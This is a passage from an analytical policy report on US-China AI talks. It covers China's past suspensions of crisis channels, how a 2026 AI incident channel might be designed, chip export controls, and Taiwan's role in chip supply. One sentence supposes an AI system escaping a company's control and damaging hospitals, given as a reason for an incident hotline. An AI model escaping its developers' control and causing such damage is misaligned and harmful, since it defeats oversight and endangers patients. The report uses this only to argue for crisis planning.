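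A more skeptical account begins with the fact that all three results on AI came during or after the Woodside summit, which had eased relations on several subjects at once. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to promise human control of nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France already had. China waited for a summit to make that promise. Neither side seems to have given up anything in doing so, since American policy already required human control and there is no sign that China planned to abandon it.

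The timing supports the skeptics less than it seems to. ChatGPT, which brought AI risk to presidents' attention, appeared in November 2022, so there was little time for a US–China agreement on AI before Woodside even if relations had been good. Woodside was also much less than détente, because it left the disputes over chips, Taiwan and tariffs unresolved. It did restore regular contact between the two governments, and the Lima statement may well have depended on that. The events of 2023 and 2024 are good evidence that a parallel promise on AI does not require a general thaw, but they are consistent with the view that it requires leaders who are willing to meet.

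The skeptics have a stronger argument when they point out that China gave up nothing by making the promise. Its agreement therefore does not show that Beijing would accept a real restriction while the chip controls remained. In Geneva, the Americans wanted to talk about risk but had nothing to offer in return, and Chinese officials brought up the controls.

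## China's suspension of dialogue, 2022 to 2024

The Biden administration's guardrails depended on open lines of communication. Beijing closed several of them in August 2022, refused a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, and stopped nuclear arms control talks in July 2024. Each time it said that American conduct had undermined the conditions for talks. If China treated an AI incident channel the same way, the channel could fail just when the two governments were most likely to misread an accident as an attack.

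### Earlier breaks

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the military detained its crew of 24. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, asked at once to see someone at the foreign ministry and waited almost 12 hours. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who worked on the crisis, says in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the ministry apparently had no round-the-clock desk and that most senior leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. The ministry then promised access to the crew, but officers on Hainan delayed it. Negotiations nearly stopped when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America. The crew went home after 11 days.

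Much of that silence came from a slow system, but China's suspensions over arms sales to Taiwan were deliberate. China halted military exchanges after Washington announced sales in October 2008 and again in January 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. In March 2009, soon after the first of these breaks ended, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, and American officials called their counterparts. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalled in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023). The two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later.

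Washington has also cut contact to show disapproval. It suspended military exchanges after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and did not resume them until 1993. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld allowed exchanges only case by case.

### The eight measures of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022, the first speaker of the House to visit in 25 years. China claims Taiwan as its territory and considered the visit a breach of American promises to have only unofficial ties with the island. The Biden administration replied that Congress makes its own decisions and that American policy had not changed. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried and failed to reach their Chinese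 counterparts.

China began large military exercises around Taiwan on 4 August. The next day it sanctioned Pelosi and announced eight measures against the United States. It canceled three sets of military talks and suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

| Channel | Measure | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
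| Talks between regional military commanders | Canceled | September 2024 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Canceled | January 2024 |
| Military maritime safety meetings | Canceled | April 2024 |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | First half of 2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | No clear public date |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | Gradually from early 2024, with no clear public date |
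| Counternarcotics | Suspended | Agreed November 2023; working group met January 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | July 2023 |

All three sets of military talks resumed, even though China had called them "canceled" rather than "suspended". They took 17 to 25 months to resume, compared with 11 for climate and 15 for the agreement on drugs. China gave up a safety measure by canceling the maritime meetings while its forces were operating more heavily around Taiwan.

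### The balloon

In November 2022, Biden and Xi agreed in Bali to resume several of the suspended dialogues, and a week later Austin met the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia. At the end of January 2023, a large Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. Washington said it was a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a visit to Beijing that was meant to improve relations.

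An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei, but China declined (The Vibes, *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing*, 2023). Its defense ministry said that by using force the United States "did not create the due atmosphere" for talks between the two militaries (Mo, *China rejects US call for phone talks*, 2023).

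Austin called after American forces had shot down the balloon, to explain the decision. A call while the balloon was still in the air might have let China influence that decision, though Wei might not have taken that call either. In the fall of 2020, by contrast, when Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might attack before the election, Milley reached his counterpart and assured him that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland infer that Beijing answers when it thinks American military action may be imminent and wants to know what Washington intends.

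The break between the defense ministers lasted longer than the quarrel over the balloon. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, refused to hold talks with Austin in Singapore in June 2023 because Li was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons. Austin did not have a substantive conversation with a Chinese defense minister until April 2024, after China had replaced Li.

### Arms control talks in July 2024

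American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss arms control and non-proliferation. On 17 July 2024, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China would "hold off" on a second round of talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. He said Washington must respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions for dialogue" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). A State Department spokesman replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

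Taiwan may have been only part of the reason for the suspension. Lin was answering a question about American complaints that China had already declined another round and had not responded in substance to American proposals. China's nuclear arsenal was much smaller than the American one and growing quickly, so talks about limits or openness had little appeal. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, quoted by Freeman and McFarland, says Beijing puts building and concealing its ability to retaliate ahead of reducing risk. Blaming American conduct over Taiwan may have been a more graceful way for Beijing to end talks it disliked.

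### How the breaks ended

| Trigger | What China cut or refused | Length of break | What reopened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan arms sales, October 2008 | Military exchanges | About 5 months | Defense talks in Beijing soon after Barack Obama took office |
| Taiwan arms sales, January 2010 | Military exchanges, including a visit by the defense secretary | About a year | Preparations for President Hu Jintao's visit to Washington |
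| Indictment of Chinese officers, May 2014 | Cybersecurity working group | 16 months, until a new dialogue replaced it | American threat of sanctions before Xi's visit to Washington |
| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Eight channels | 11 to 25 months where the date is known | John Kerry's visit to Beijing for climate; the Woodside summit for drugs and military talks |
| Shooting down of the balloon, February 2023 | Call between defense ministers | 14 months | The Woodside summit and a new Chinese minister |
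| Taiwan arms sales, July 2024 | Arms control talks | No second round under Biden | In November 2026 China, Russia and the United States agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks |

In most of these cases, contact resumed around a meeting between the presidents. Summits allow Chinese officials to restart work that they lack the authority to restart themselves. This supports the view that better relations help, although an upcoming summit is much less than a détente.

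The two governments have also tended to create new channels after crises. They negotiated a presidential telephone link in 1998, two years after a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, and agreed on rules for military encounters in 2014, the year of the indictments. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values negotiating such arrangements as a way to repair relations but doubts that fast communication helps during most crises. An agreement to set up an AI channel is therefore weak evidence that China would use it in an emergency.

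### What China spared

When China cut off talks in August 2022, it kept its embassy in Washington open, and its list of cuts did not mention the Defense Telephone Link, the line between the two defense ministries. But Elmgren and Koh observe in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that cancelling related military talks made the link effectively unusable.

Financial regulators had more success. On 26 August, three weeks after the eight measures, Chinese officials signed an agreement allowing American inspectors to examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. Beijing had resisted such inspections for years, but without them a 2020 American law would have forced many of these companies off the exchanges. The inspections were more intrusive than anything in the climate talks, but China accepted them despite the crisis in relations because it had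 much to lose by refusing.

The suspension of July 2024 was narrower still, since China halted the arms control talks but continued restoring military contacts. A Chinese regional commander spoke to an American counterpart that September, and later that month China gave Washington some advance notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. The warning made others less likely to mistake the test for an attack, and it did not require China to discuss the size of its arsenal.

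Being civilian did little to protect a channel from suspension. Five of the eight channels on the 2022 list were civilian, including those on drugs and climate, where the United States had publicly asked for help. The channels that did best were the ones China needed for its own purposes.

### Two views of a crisis line

American officials think that cutting military contacts because relations have deteriorated removes crisis lines when they are most needed. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, called the difficulty of reaching China's armed forces "really dangerous" after the balloon affair.

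Chinese officials and scholars often see the same line as a reward for American risk-taking. American ships and aircraft patrol near China, while Chinese forces seldom patrol near the United States. If both sides can contain every collision, Washington can continue the patrols at little risk, but if it feared an uncontrolled crisis, it might stay farther away. Freeman and McFarland write that this view treats crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders". Fortune reports that Chinese leaders suspect Washington wants hotlines so it can talk its way out of the consequences of a provocation.

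That argument has some logic, but the only person who died in the 2001 collision was Chinese. The argument is also weak when neither government intended the event. If an AI system escaped a Chinese company's control and damaged American hospitals, Beijing would have an urgent reason to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The speeding argument would apply again if the two governments used the line to discuss cyberattacks by their own intelligence services, since a quick conversation could then shield a deliberate operation from retaliation.

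China's political system adds a practical obstacle. Junior officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they discuss a crisis with Americans before the leadership has settled on a position, which may take days. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but when Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

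Beijing also regards dialogue as something Washington wants and Beijing can therefore withhold. In demanding "necessary conditions," Lin treated arms control talks as a favor to the United States. Chinese officials would add that crisis lines deal only with symptoms, and that stability requires Washington to respect China's position on Taiwan and its political system. This links dialogue to the wider relationship, although American eagerness for talks makes that linkage more tempting. Some critics cited by the Congressional Research Service have long argued that U.S. officials gave China's armed forces leverage by showing so openly that they valued military contacts.

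### What suspension gained

China's suspension of dialogue did not stop the US conduct on Taiwan that had provoked it. Washington approved more than $1 billion in arms sales to Taiwan within a month of the August 2022 measures, and about $2 billion three months after China halted the arms control talks. Washington also kept its sanctions on Li Shangfu, even though Beijing made lifting them a condition for a meeting with Austin.

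Washington may have restrained itself in less visible ways, though the arms sales that officials considered but never proposed cannot be counted. In 2011 the Obama administration upgraded Taiwan's old F-16 fighters instead of selling it the 66 new ones it had requested. Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor, had promised to visit Taiwan but instead met its president in California in April 2023. In both cases American officials had reason to fear a wider Chinese reaction, including military exercises, so the loss of dialogue was probably a minor consideration.

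China did win one clear concession in a different field. In November 2023, as the two presidents agreed to resume counternarcotics work, the US Commerce Department removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its export blacklist. The department had listed the institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, and Chinese officials had called the listing an obstacle to cooperation on drugs. Washington badly wanted fewer fentanyl ingredients to leave China, and it gave up little by delisting the institute.

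In the case of the cyber working group, the United States had the leverage. China suspended the group in 2014 over the indictments, but Washington did not withdraw them. In September 2015, with American sanctions looming before Xi's state visit, China agreed to a new dialogue on cybercrime and promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Suspension seems to work best when the other side urgently needs the channel and can restore it with a minor concession. An AI incident channel could meet both conditions, because a government that had just lost control of its networks might concede a lot for information about the model attacking them.

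### Design choices for AI talks

In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, alongside a planned memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The record offers some guidance for the channel. Presidents should approve it in advance, since Chinese officials need that authority, but working-level staff should run it. If a leader had to approve every message, the channel could stall whenever that leader was traveling, as negotiations did in 2001. Keeping the meetings quiet would also help, because a government gains less publicity from canceling a meeting that few people know about. From the 1950s until Kissinger's visit in 1971, American and Chinese diplomats held low-profile talks, even though the talks were often unfriendly and their governments did not recognize each other.

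Choosing which ministry should run the channel is harder. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military ones are especially sensitive to political shocks. The 2022 suspensions only partly support them, since China cut both military and civilian dialogues but restored some of the civilian ones sooner. For the United States, they suggest the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. For China, they suggest either the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, or the Cyberspace Administration in the lead. Putting the regulator in the lead looks better because the foreign ministry manages the whole relationship and announced the suspensions of 2022 and 2024, and its promises in 2001 did not bind the armed forces. Even so, Elmgren and Koh are probably too hopeful that the regulator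 could pass a warning to technical staff without first asking its political superiors.

Both sides need people on duty at all hours who understand the technology. In 2001 a Chinese official said the American plane had run into the Chinese fighter. Prueher, a former naval aviator, replied that a slower aircraft could not overtake a faster one. The official did not accept this, which suggests that expertise on one side is not enough. In an AI incident, staff would need to compare server logs, identify the model and judge whether its behavior looked like a malfunction.

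Contact should also be as automatic as possible. The Defense Telephone Link works by request, and the other side has at least 48 hours to respond, so it can easily refuse. For AI, each government could instead send a standard written notice whenever an incident met agreed criteria, without asking for a conversation. Freeman and McFarland favor a text line on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without giving a formal reply. The warning would then arrive even if the receiving government was refusing to talk. Automatic notices can continue when relations break down. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

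Elmgren and Koh recommend regular meetings and test messages, which would keep the equipment and procedures working, but Sedney's experience shows that a line can pass every test and still fail in a crisis. Elmgren and Koh would also limit the channel to technical facts about shared dangers and have attacks by governments handled elsewhere, which would answer the Chinese worry about shielding American provocations. In the first hours of an attack, however, neither government may know whether a state, a criminal or a faulty model caused it, so the rules should let either side send a warning before deciding who is to blame.

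## Chips, export controls and Taiwan, 2020 to 2026

Disputes over Taiwan caused most of China's suspensions of dialogue with Washington. Taiwan also makes most of the chips that train advanced AI models. American companies could not build AI at the present scale without those chips, and Chinese companies want more of them than Washington will allow. Chips and Taiwan affect what each government wants from the AI talks, even if officials keep both subjects off the agenda.

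### Why advanced AI depends on Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. In 2025 it produced over 90 percent of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW. Its share of all contract chipmaking is smaller. The research firm TrendForce, cited by Focus Taiwan, put it at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, counting only companies that exclusively make other firms' chips. Zeng (2026), writing for the research firm IDC, uses a wider definition of the industry and expects 44 percent for the year. The 90 percent figure matters most for AI because developers train large models on the newest chips, and factories that make older chips cannot supply them.

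Companies in the United States, including Nvidia and AMD, design most AI processors, largely with American software. TSMC then prints the design onto silicon wafers. For the finest patterns, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Chinese manufacturers use older machines and print the same layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

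The last main step is packaging. TSMC mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of it from South Korean companies, so that data reaches the processor fast enough to keep it in use. Its main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its monthly targets to 165,000 wafers for its 3-nanometer process and 125,000 for CoWoS. AI companies depend on the Netherlands for machines and South Korea for memory almost as much as they depend on Taiwan for factories, but Taiwan is the only one of the three that China claims as its territory.

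### The plants in Arizona

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build factories in the United States, and its planned investment in Phoenix, Arizona, has since grown to $265 billion. The table draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and, for the packaging target, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. Names such as "3-nanometer" and "A16" identify generations of technology and are not measurements of anything on the chip.

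| Plant | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First | Has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024 |
| Second | Building complete; 3-nanometer chips in volume planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due from September 2027; 2-nanometer and A16 chips planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Early construction work |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026; no production date |
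| Packaging | Early construction work; advanced packaging planned before 2029 |

The first plant can make processors for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but Nvidia designed the next generation, Rubin, for a 3-nanometer process. Most AI processors made in Phoenix will also have to go to Asia for packaging until the new packaging plant opens. A blockade of Taiwan before then could leave American companies with wafers they could not easily turn into working AI chips.

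Once TSMC has finished all its announced plants, around 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Haver Analytics argues that the overseas plants reinforce Taiwan's position because research, trial production and the most valuable know-how remain on the island. That is probably right for the rest of this decade. If Taiwan's factories were lost in that time, the Arizona plants could make up for only part of the loss.

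### US controls from 2020 to January 2025

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring companies worldwide to get a license before using American technology or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC relies on American equipment, the rule gave Washington control over its sales to Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

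The October 2022 rules applied to all of China. They covered Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, along with chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which the rules did not cover because they exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

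In October 2023 the Commerce Department began to set limits based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size, so slowing the connections between chips no longer exempted them. The new limits covered the A800 and H800. The department also required licenses for certain sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, which made it harder for them to buy through foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which had less processing power but plenty of fast memory, making it better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

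The December 2024 rules restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own AI processors. The rules also covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended to foreign-made products, including those of South Korean companies. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

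In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which regulated sales of advanced chips worldwide. It aimed to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. The United States and 18 close partners could trade freely. Most other countries would need licenses and face a cap on the total computing power they could import. The United States would almost always refuse licenses for China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also restricted exports of the numerical parameters of the most powerful closed AI models. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

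### From controls to bargaining chips

Biden's officials had refused to trade chip controls for concessions on other issues, but the second Trump administration began doing so within months. In May 2025 it told chip-design software companies that they needed licenses to sell to China. In July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also reportedly held back other controls during the tariff talks.

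The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. Some former officials objected that Washington was exchanging national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, which earlier administrations had refused to do when China proposed it.

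On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced its widest controls yet on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and each government suspended its new measure for a year. The exchange gave each side good reason to think that a new control would at least get the other to negotiate.

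The largest concession came on 8 December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, its second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set the terms in January. Exporters had to show that sales would not reduce supply for American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

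The government also wanted 25 percent of the sales revenue, which it collected as an import tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan for testing. This may be illegal, because federal law forbids fees in connection with export licenses and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff exempts most chips for domestic use, which suggests that the tariff's purpose is to charge for licenses. Supporters can reply that a company could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States.

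Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that China and Hong Kong had received only a "very small quantity" (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, Quaggin, 2026). By then, Beijing's own limits on imports were a large part of the reason. The United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent. In August Beijing let the two companies import some, but required them to keep most of that allowance outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James, 2026).

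Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of US-approved AI chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, a day after Washington filed its rule on remote access to chips, the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. China wanted to depend less on American technology, even though its companies were short of computing power.

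### China's own controls

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These metals go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October 2025 China also claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington had done with chips in 2020. The table's date for gallium, germanium and antimony comes from Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

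| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licenses for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Licenses for five more rare earths and for some foreign-made goods, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Bans and licenses for 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | Draft |

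Beijing has kept the April 2025 licensing requirements throughout the truce, so it can still slow shipments case by case without breaking its promise. It could also soon reimpose the October controls, because it extended their suspension by only two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports.

The draft of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, central government work or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials call the revision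 routine and say it targets no country. But it would give China a counterpart to the American chip rules, in a field where China had mostly been a buyer.

The draft could also affect AI safety work. It covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but it exempts access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). American testers could therefore still send questions to a Chinese model over the internet, but they might need Beijing's permission to examine a copy on their own computers, where they could test it more thoroughly.

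### How chips tie the AI talks to Taiwan

A war or blockade would cut the supply of chips. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and has usually stored less than two weeks' worth of natural gas, while TSMC's plants need power around the clock. Existing data centers would keep running, but their owners could not expand them much or replace many worn-out chips. AI agreements would also be harder to verify if production scattered to new, less open factories. Advanced AI chips are easier to track while one company makes almost all of them, and limits based on counting chips would probably rely on TSMC's records.

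Fear of falling behind in AI could make a conflict more likely. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI would soon give the United States a decisive military advantage, they might see a blockade of Taiwan as their last chance to slow American AI development. American export controls have reduced what China would lose in a blockade, because it already gets few of TSMC's best AI chips. American leaders who feared a Chinese lead might tighten the controls or prepare to destroy TSMC's plants if China seized them.

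There is no public evidence that either government is planning on this basis. A blockade would hurt China's economy at once but take months or years to affect American AI. Nobody can measure a lead in AI well enough to know that it is about to become decisive. Still, an agreement that convinced each side that the other was not racing toward a decisive lead would remove one possible reason for a war over Taiwan, which is an argument for starting AI talks before a settlement there.

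The most immediate connection between AI and Taiwan is diplomatic. Xi and Trump discuss both at the same summits, and Beijing has made clear that it considers Taiwan more important.

### Taiwan at the summits of 2026

In Beijing in May, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue" and warned that mishandling it would lead to "clashes and even conflicts". The first American account of the meeting did not mention Taiwan, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*. Trump later said that Xi did not want to see a fight for independence, and that a war 9,500 miles away was the last thing Americans wanted. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American policy had not changed.

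Trump also said he had discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Xi, and he called them "a very good negotiating chip". In 1982 President Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that a package worth more than $14 billion was still waiting for a White House review in September. Harding wanted Trump to tell Xi that arms sales would depend on Taiwan's needs and American law and were not open to negotiation.

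The September summit in Washington settled nothing on Taiwan. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), saw no agreement on any major geopolitical dispute and no progress on regulating AI. According to Xinhua's account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), Xi urged Trump in Shenzhen in November to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. This is long-standing American wording, so Xi gained nothing new in public. Beijing would prefer Washington to say that it "opposes" independence.

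It is less clear whether Xi has gained a delay in arms sales. The $14 billion package remained stalled in mid-November, but an $11 billion package from December 2025 was going ahead, and Taiwan had recently received five long-delayed F-16 fighters. *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defense expert, who blames the delays on limited production, since American forces are using some of the same missiles in the war with Iran. Limited production explains slow deliveries better than it explains the delay to the $14 billion package, which the White House has yet to approve.

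China responded to the December 2025 arms sale to Taiwan by sanctioning American defense companies, yet it agreed to AI talks five months later. So a large arms sale does not automatically rule out cooperation on AI. But the AI dialogue did not exist at the time of the sale, so Beijing could not suspend it. If Trump approves the $14 billion package, China's response will be a much better test of whether Beijing is willing to keep AI talks separate from arms sales.

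### Whether dependence on TSMC deters war

Many Taiwanese officials and commentators speak of a "silicon shield", a phrase that the journalist Craig Addison popularized in a 2001 book. The idea is that China will not attack because a war would destroy factories that its own economy needs, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs those factories even more. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output.

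The argument that China's need for Taiwanese chips deters it from invading has become weaker. China still buys many chips from Taiwan for phones, cars and other products, but each tightening of American controls reduces its share of the most valuable ones, as do Beijing's own limits on H200 imports. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC was founded in 1987, for reasons unrelated to chips. A Chinese leader who thought Taiwan was about to become permanently separate might accept an enormous economic loss, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and lost most of its gas trade with Europe.

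China could not simply capture TSMC and keep its plants running, because they need Dutch machines, American software, imported chemicals and thousands of engineers, many of whom might flee or refuse to work. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in a 2021 article, *Broken Nest*, that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself so that an invader would gain nothing. But the threat would not deter China much if chips were never its main reason for wanting Taiwan, and carrying it out would hurt the United States at least as much as China.

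The American part of the argument is stronger for now. As long as the largest American companies depend on TSMC, any president would have strong reasons to keep China from controlling the island. The Arizona plants will gradually weaken those reasons, which worries some Taiwanese, although most of the newest capacity will stay in Taiwan even after TSMC completes them. We cannot tell from history how much the shield contributes to peace, because China did not invade in the decades before TSMC became important either. American military power and the difficulty of landing an army across the Taiwan Strait are a simpler explanation for both periods. Dependence on TSMC probably makes war somewhat less likely, but relying on it would be unwise, especially against a blockade that China could start gradually and call off.

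### Whether controls belong in the AI talks

Chinese officials have wanted chip controls on the agenda since the Geneva meeting of 2024. They argue that a government has little reason to accept limits on its AI while its rival is already limiting its access to chips. An agreement that froze both countries' computing power would also lock in an American advantage that the controls helped to create.

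Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of AI negotiations with China. Harding agrees, and urges the administration to reject any agreement that weakens them. One good reason is that if Washington sold chips in exchange for safety commitments, it could not take the chips back, while Beijing could drop the commitments at any time, perhaps without anyone noticing. Harding doubts that guardrails without verification or enforcement would restrain China at all.

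A third group thinks the controls could help Washington get an agreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that democracies should use chip controls to gain a clear lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. A country that is behind and short of chips has more reason to accept limits on the race. But the controls give Washington this leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for the right offer. Otherwise, China gains nothing by making an offer and will work on doing without American chips.

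Washington's leverage from the controls is also shrinking. Harding quotes analysts who expect China's AI industry to have enough computing power within 24 to 36 months. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the controls partly on commercial grounds and said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If China will soon make enough good chips of its own, Washington should trade the controls early or give up on trading them.

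The H200 sales offer some evidence on what such a trade could achieve. Washington relaxed an important control and got money in return, but no public commitment on AI safety. It does not seem to have asked for one, so this doesn't show that China would have refused. But Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which suggests that it would not have conceded much to get them. It has reportedly pressed harder for high-bandwidth memory, which would help Chinese companies make their own processors. Washington is least willing to sell the things China wants most, because they would strengthen China long after any agreement had lapsed.

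Whether the two governments have to negotiate over the export controls depends on what they are trying to agree. They made their 2024 promise on nuclear weapons and their 2026 plan for an incident channel with most of the controls in place. Washington had loosened the H200 rule before the 2026 plan, but there is no sign that Beijing made that a condition. Negotiators could hardly avoid the controls if they sought verified limits on training powerful models, because inspectors would have to count chips and each government would want to know how many more the other could buy or make.

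An American president might not be able to deliver a concession on chips. Several bills before Congress in September 2026 would restrict sales to China, and a court could strike down the 25 percent charge on the H200. Chinese officials who know what happened to Nixon's trade agreement would have reason to ask for concessions that Congress could not take back.

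## Whether AI risk can be separated from the contest for AI power

The best argument that AI risk must be negotiated together with the wider rivalry is that both concern the same technology. Washington restricts advanced chips because they help a country build stronger AI, and any serious agreement on AI's risks would have to restrain stronger AI too. The United States and the Soviet Union could fight smallpox together without affecting their armed forces, but a limit on training powerful models would hold back the same systems that write software, speed up research and find weaknesses in foreign networks. Any such limit favors one side, and both governments will want to know which, because they might one day fight each other.

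### Gains compared with a rival's

The political scientist Joseph Grieco gave this argument its best-known form in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state may refuse an agreement that would leave it better off if the agreement would help its partner more, because the partner could later become an enemy. He wrote the value of an agreement to a state as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much the state cares about the difference. *k* is higher between old enemies than between allies.

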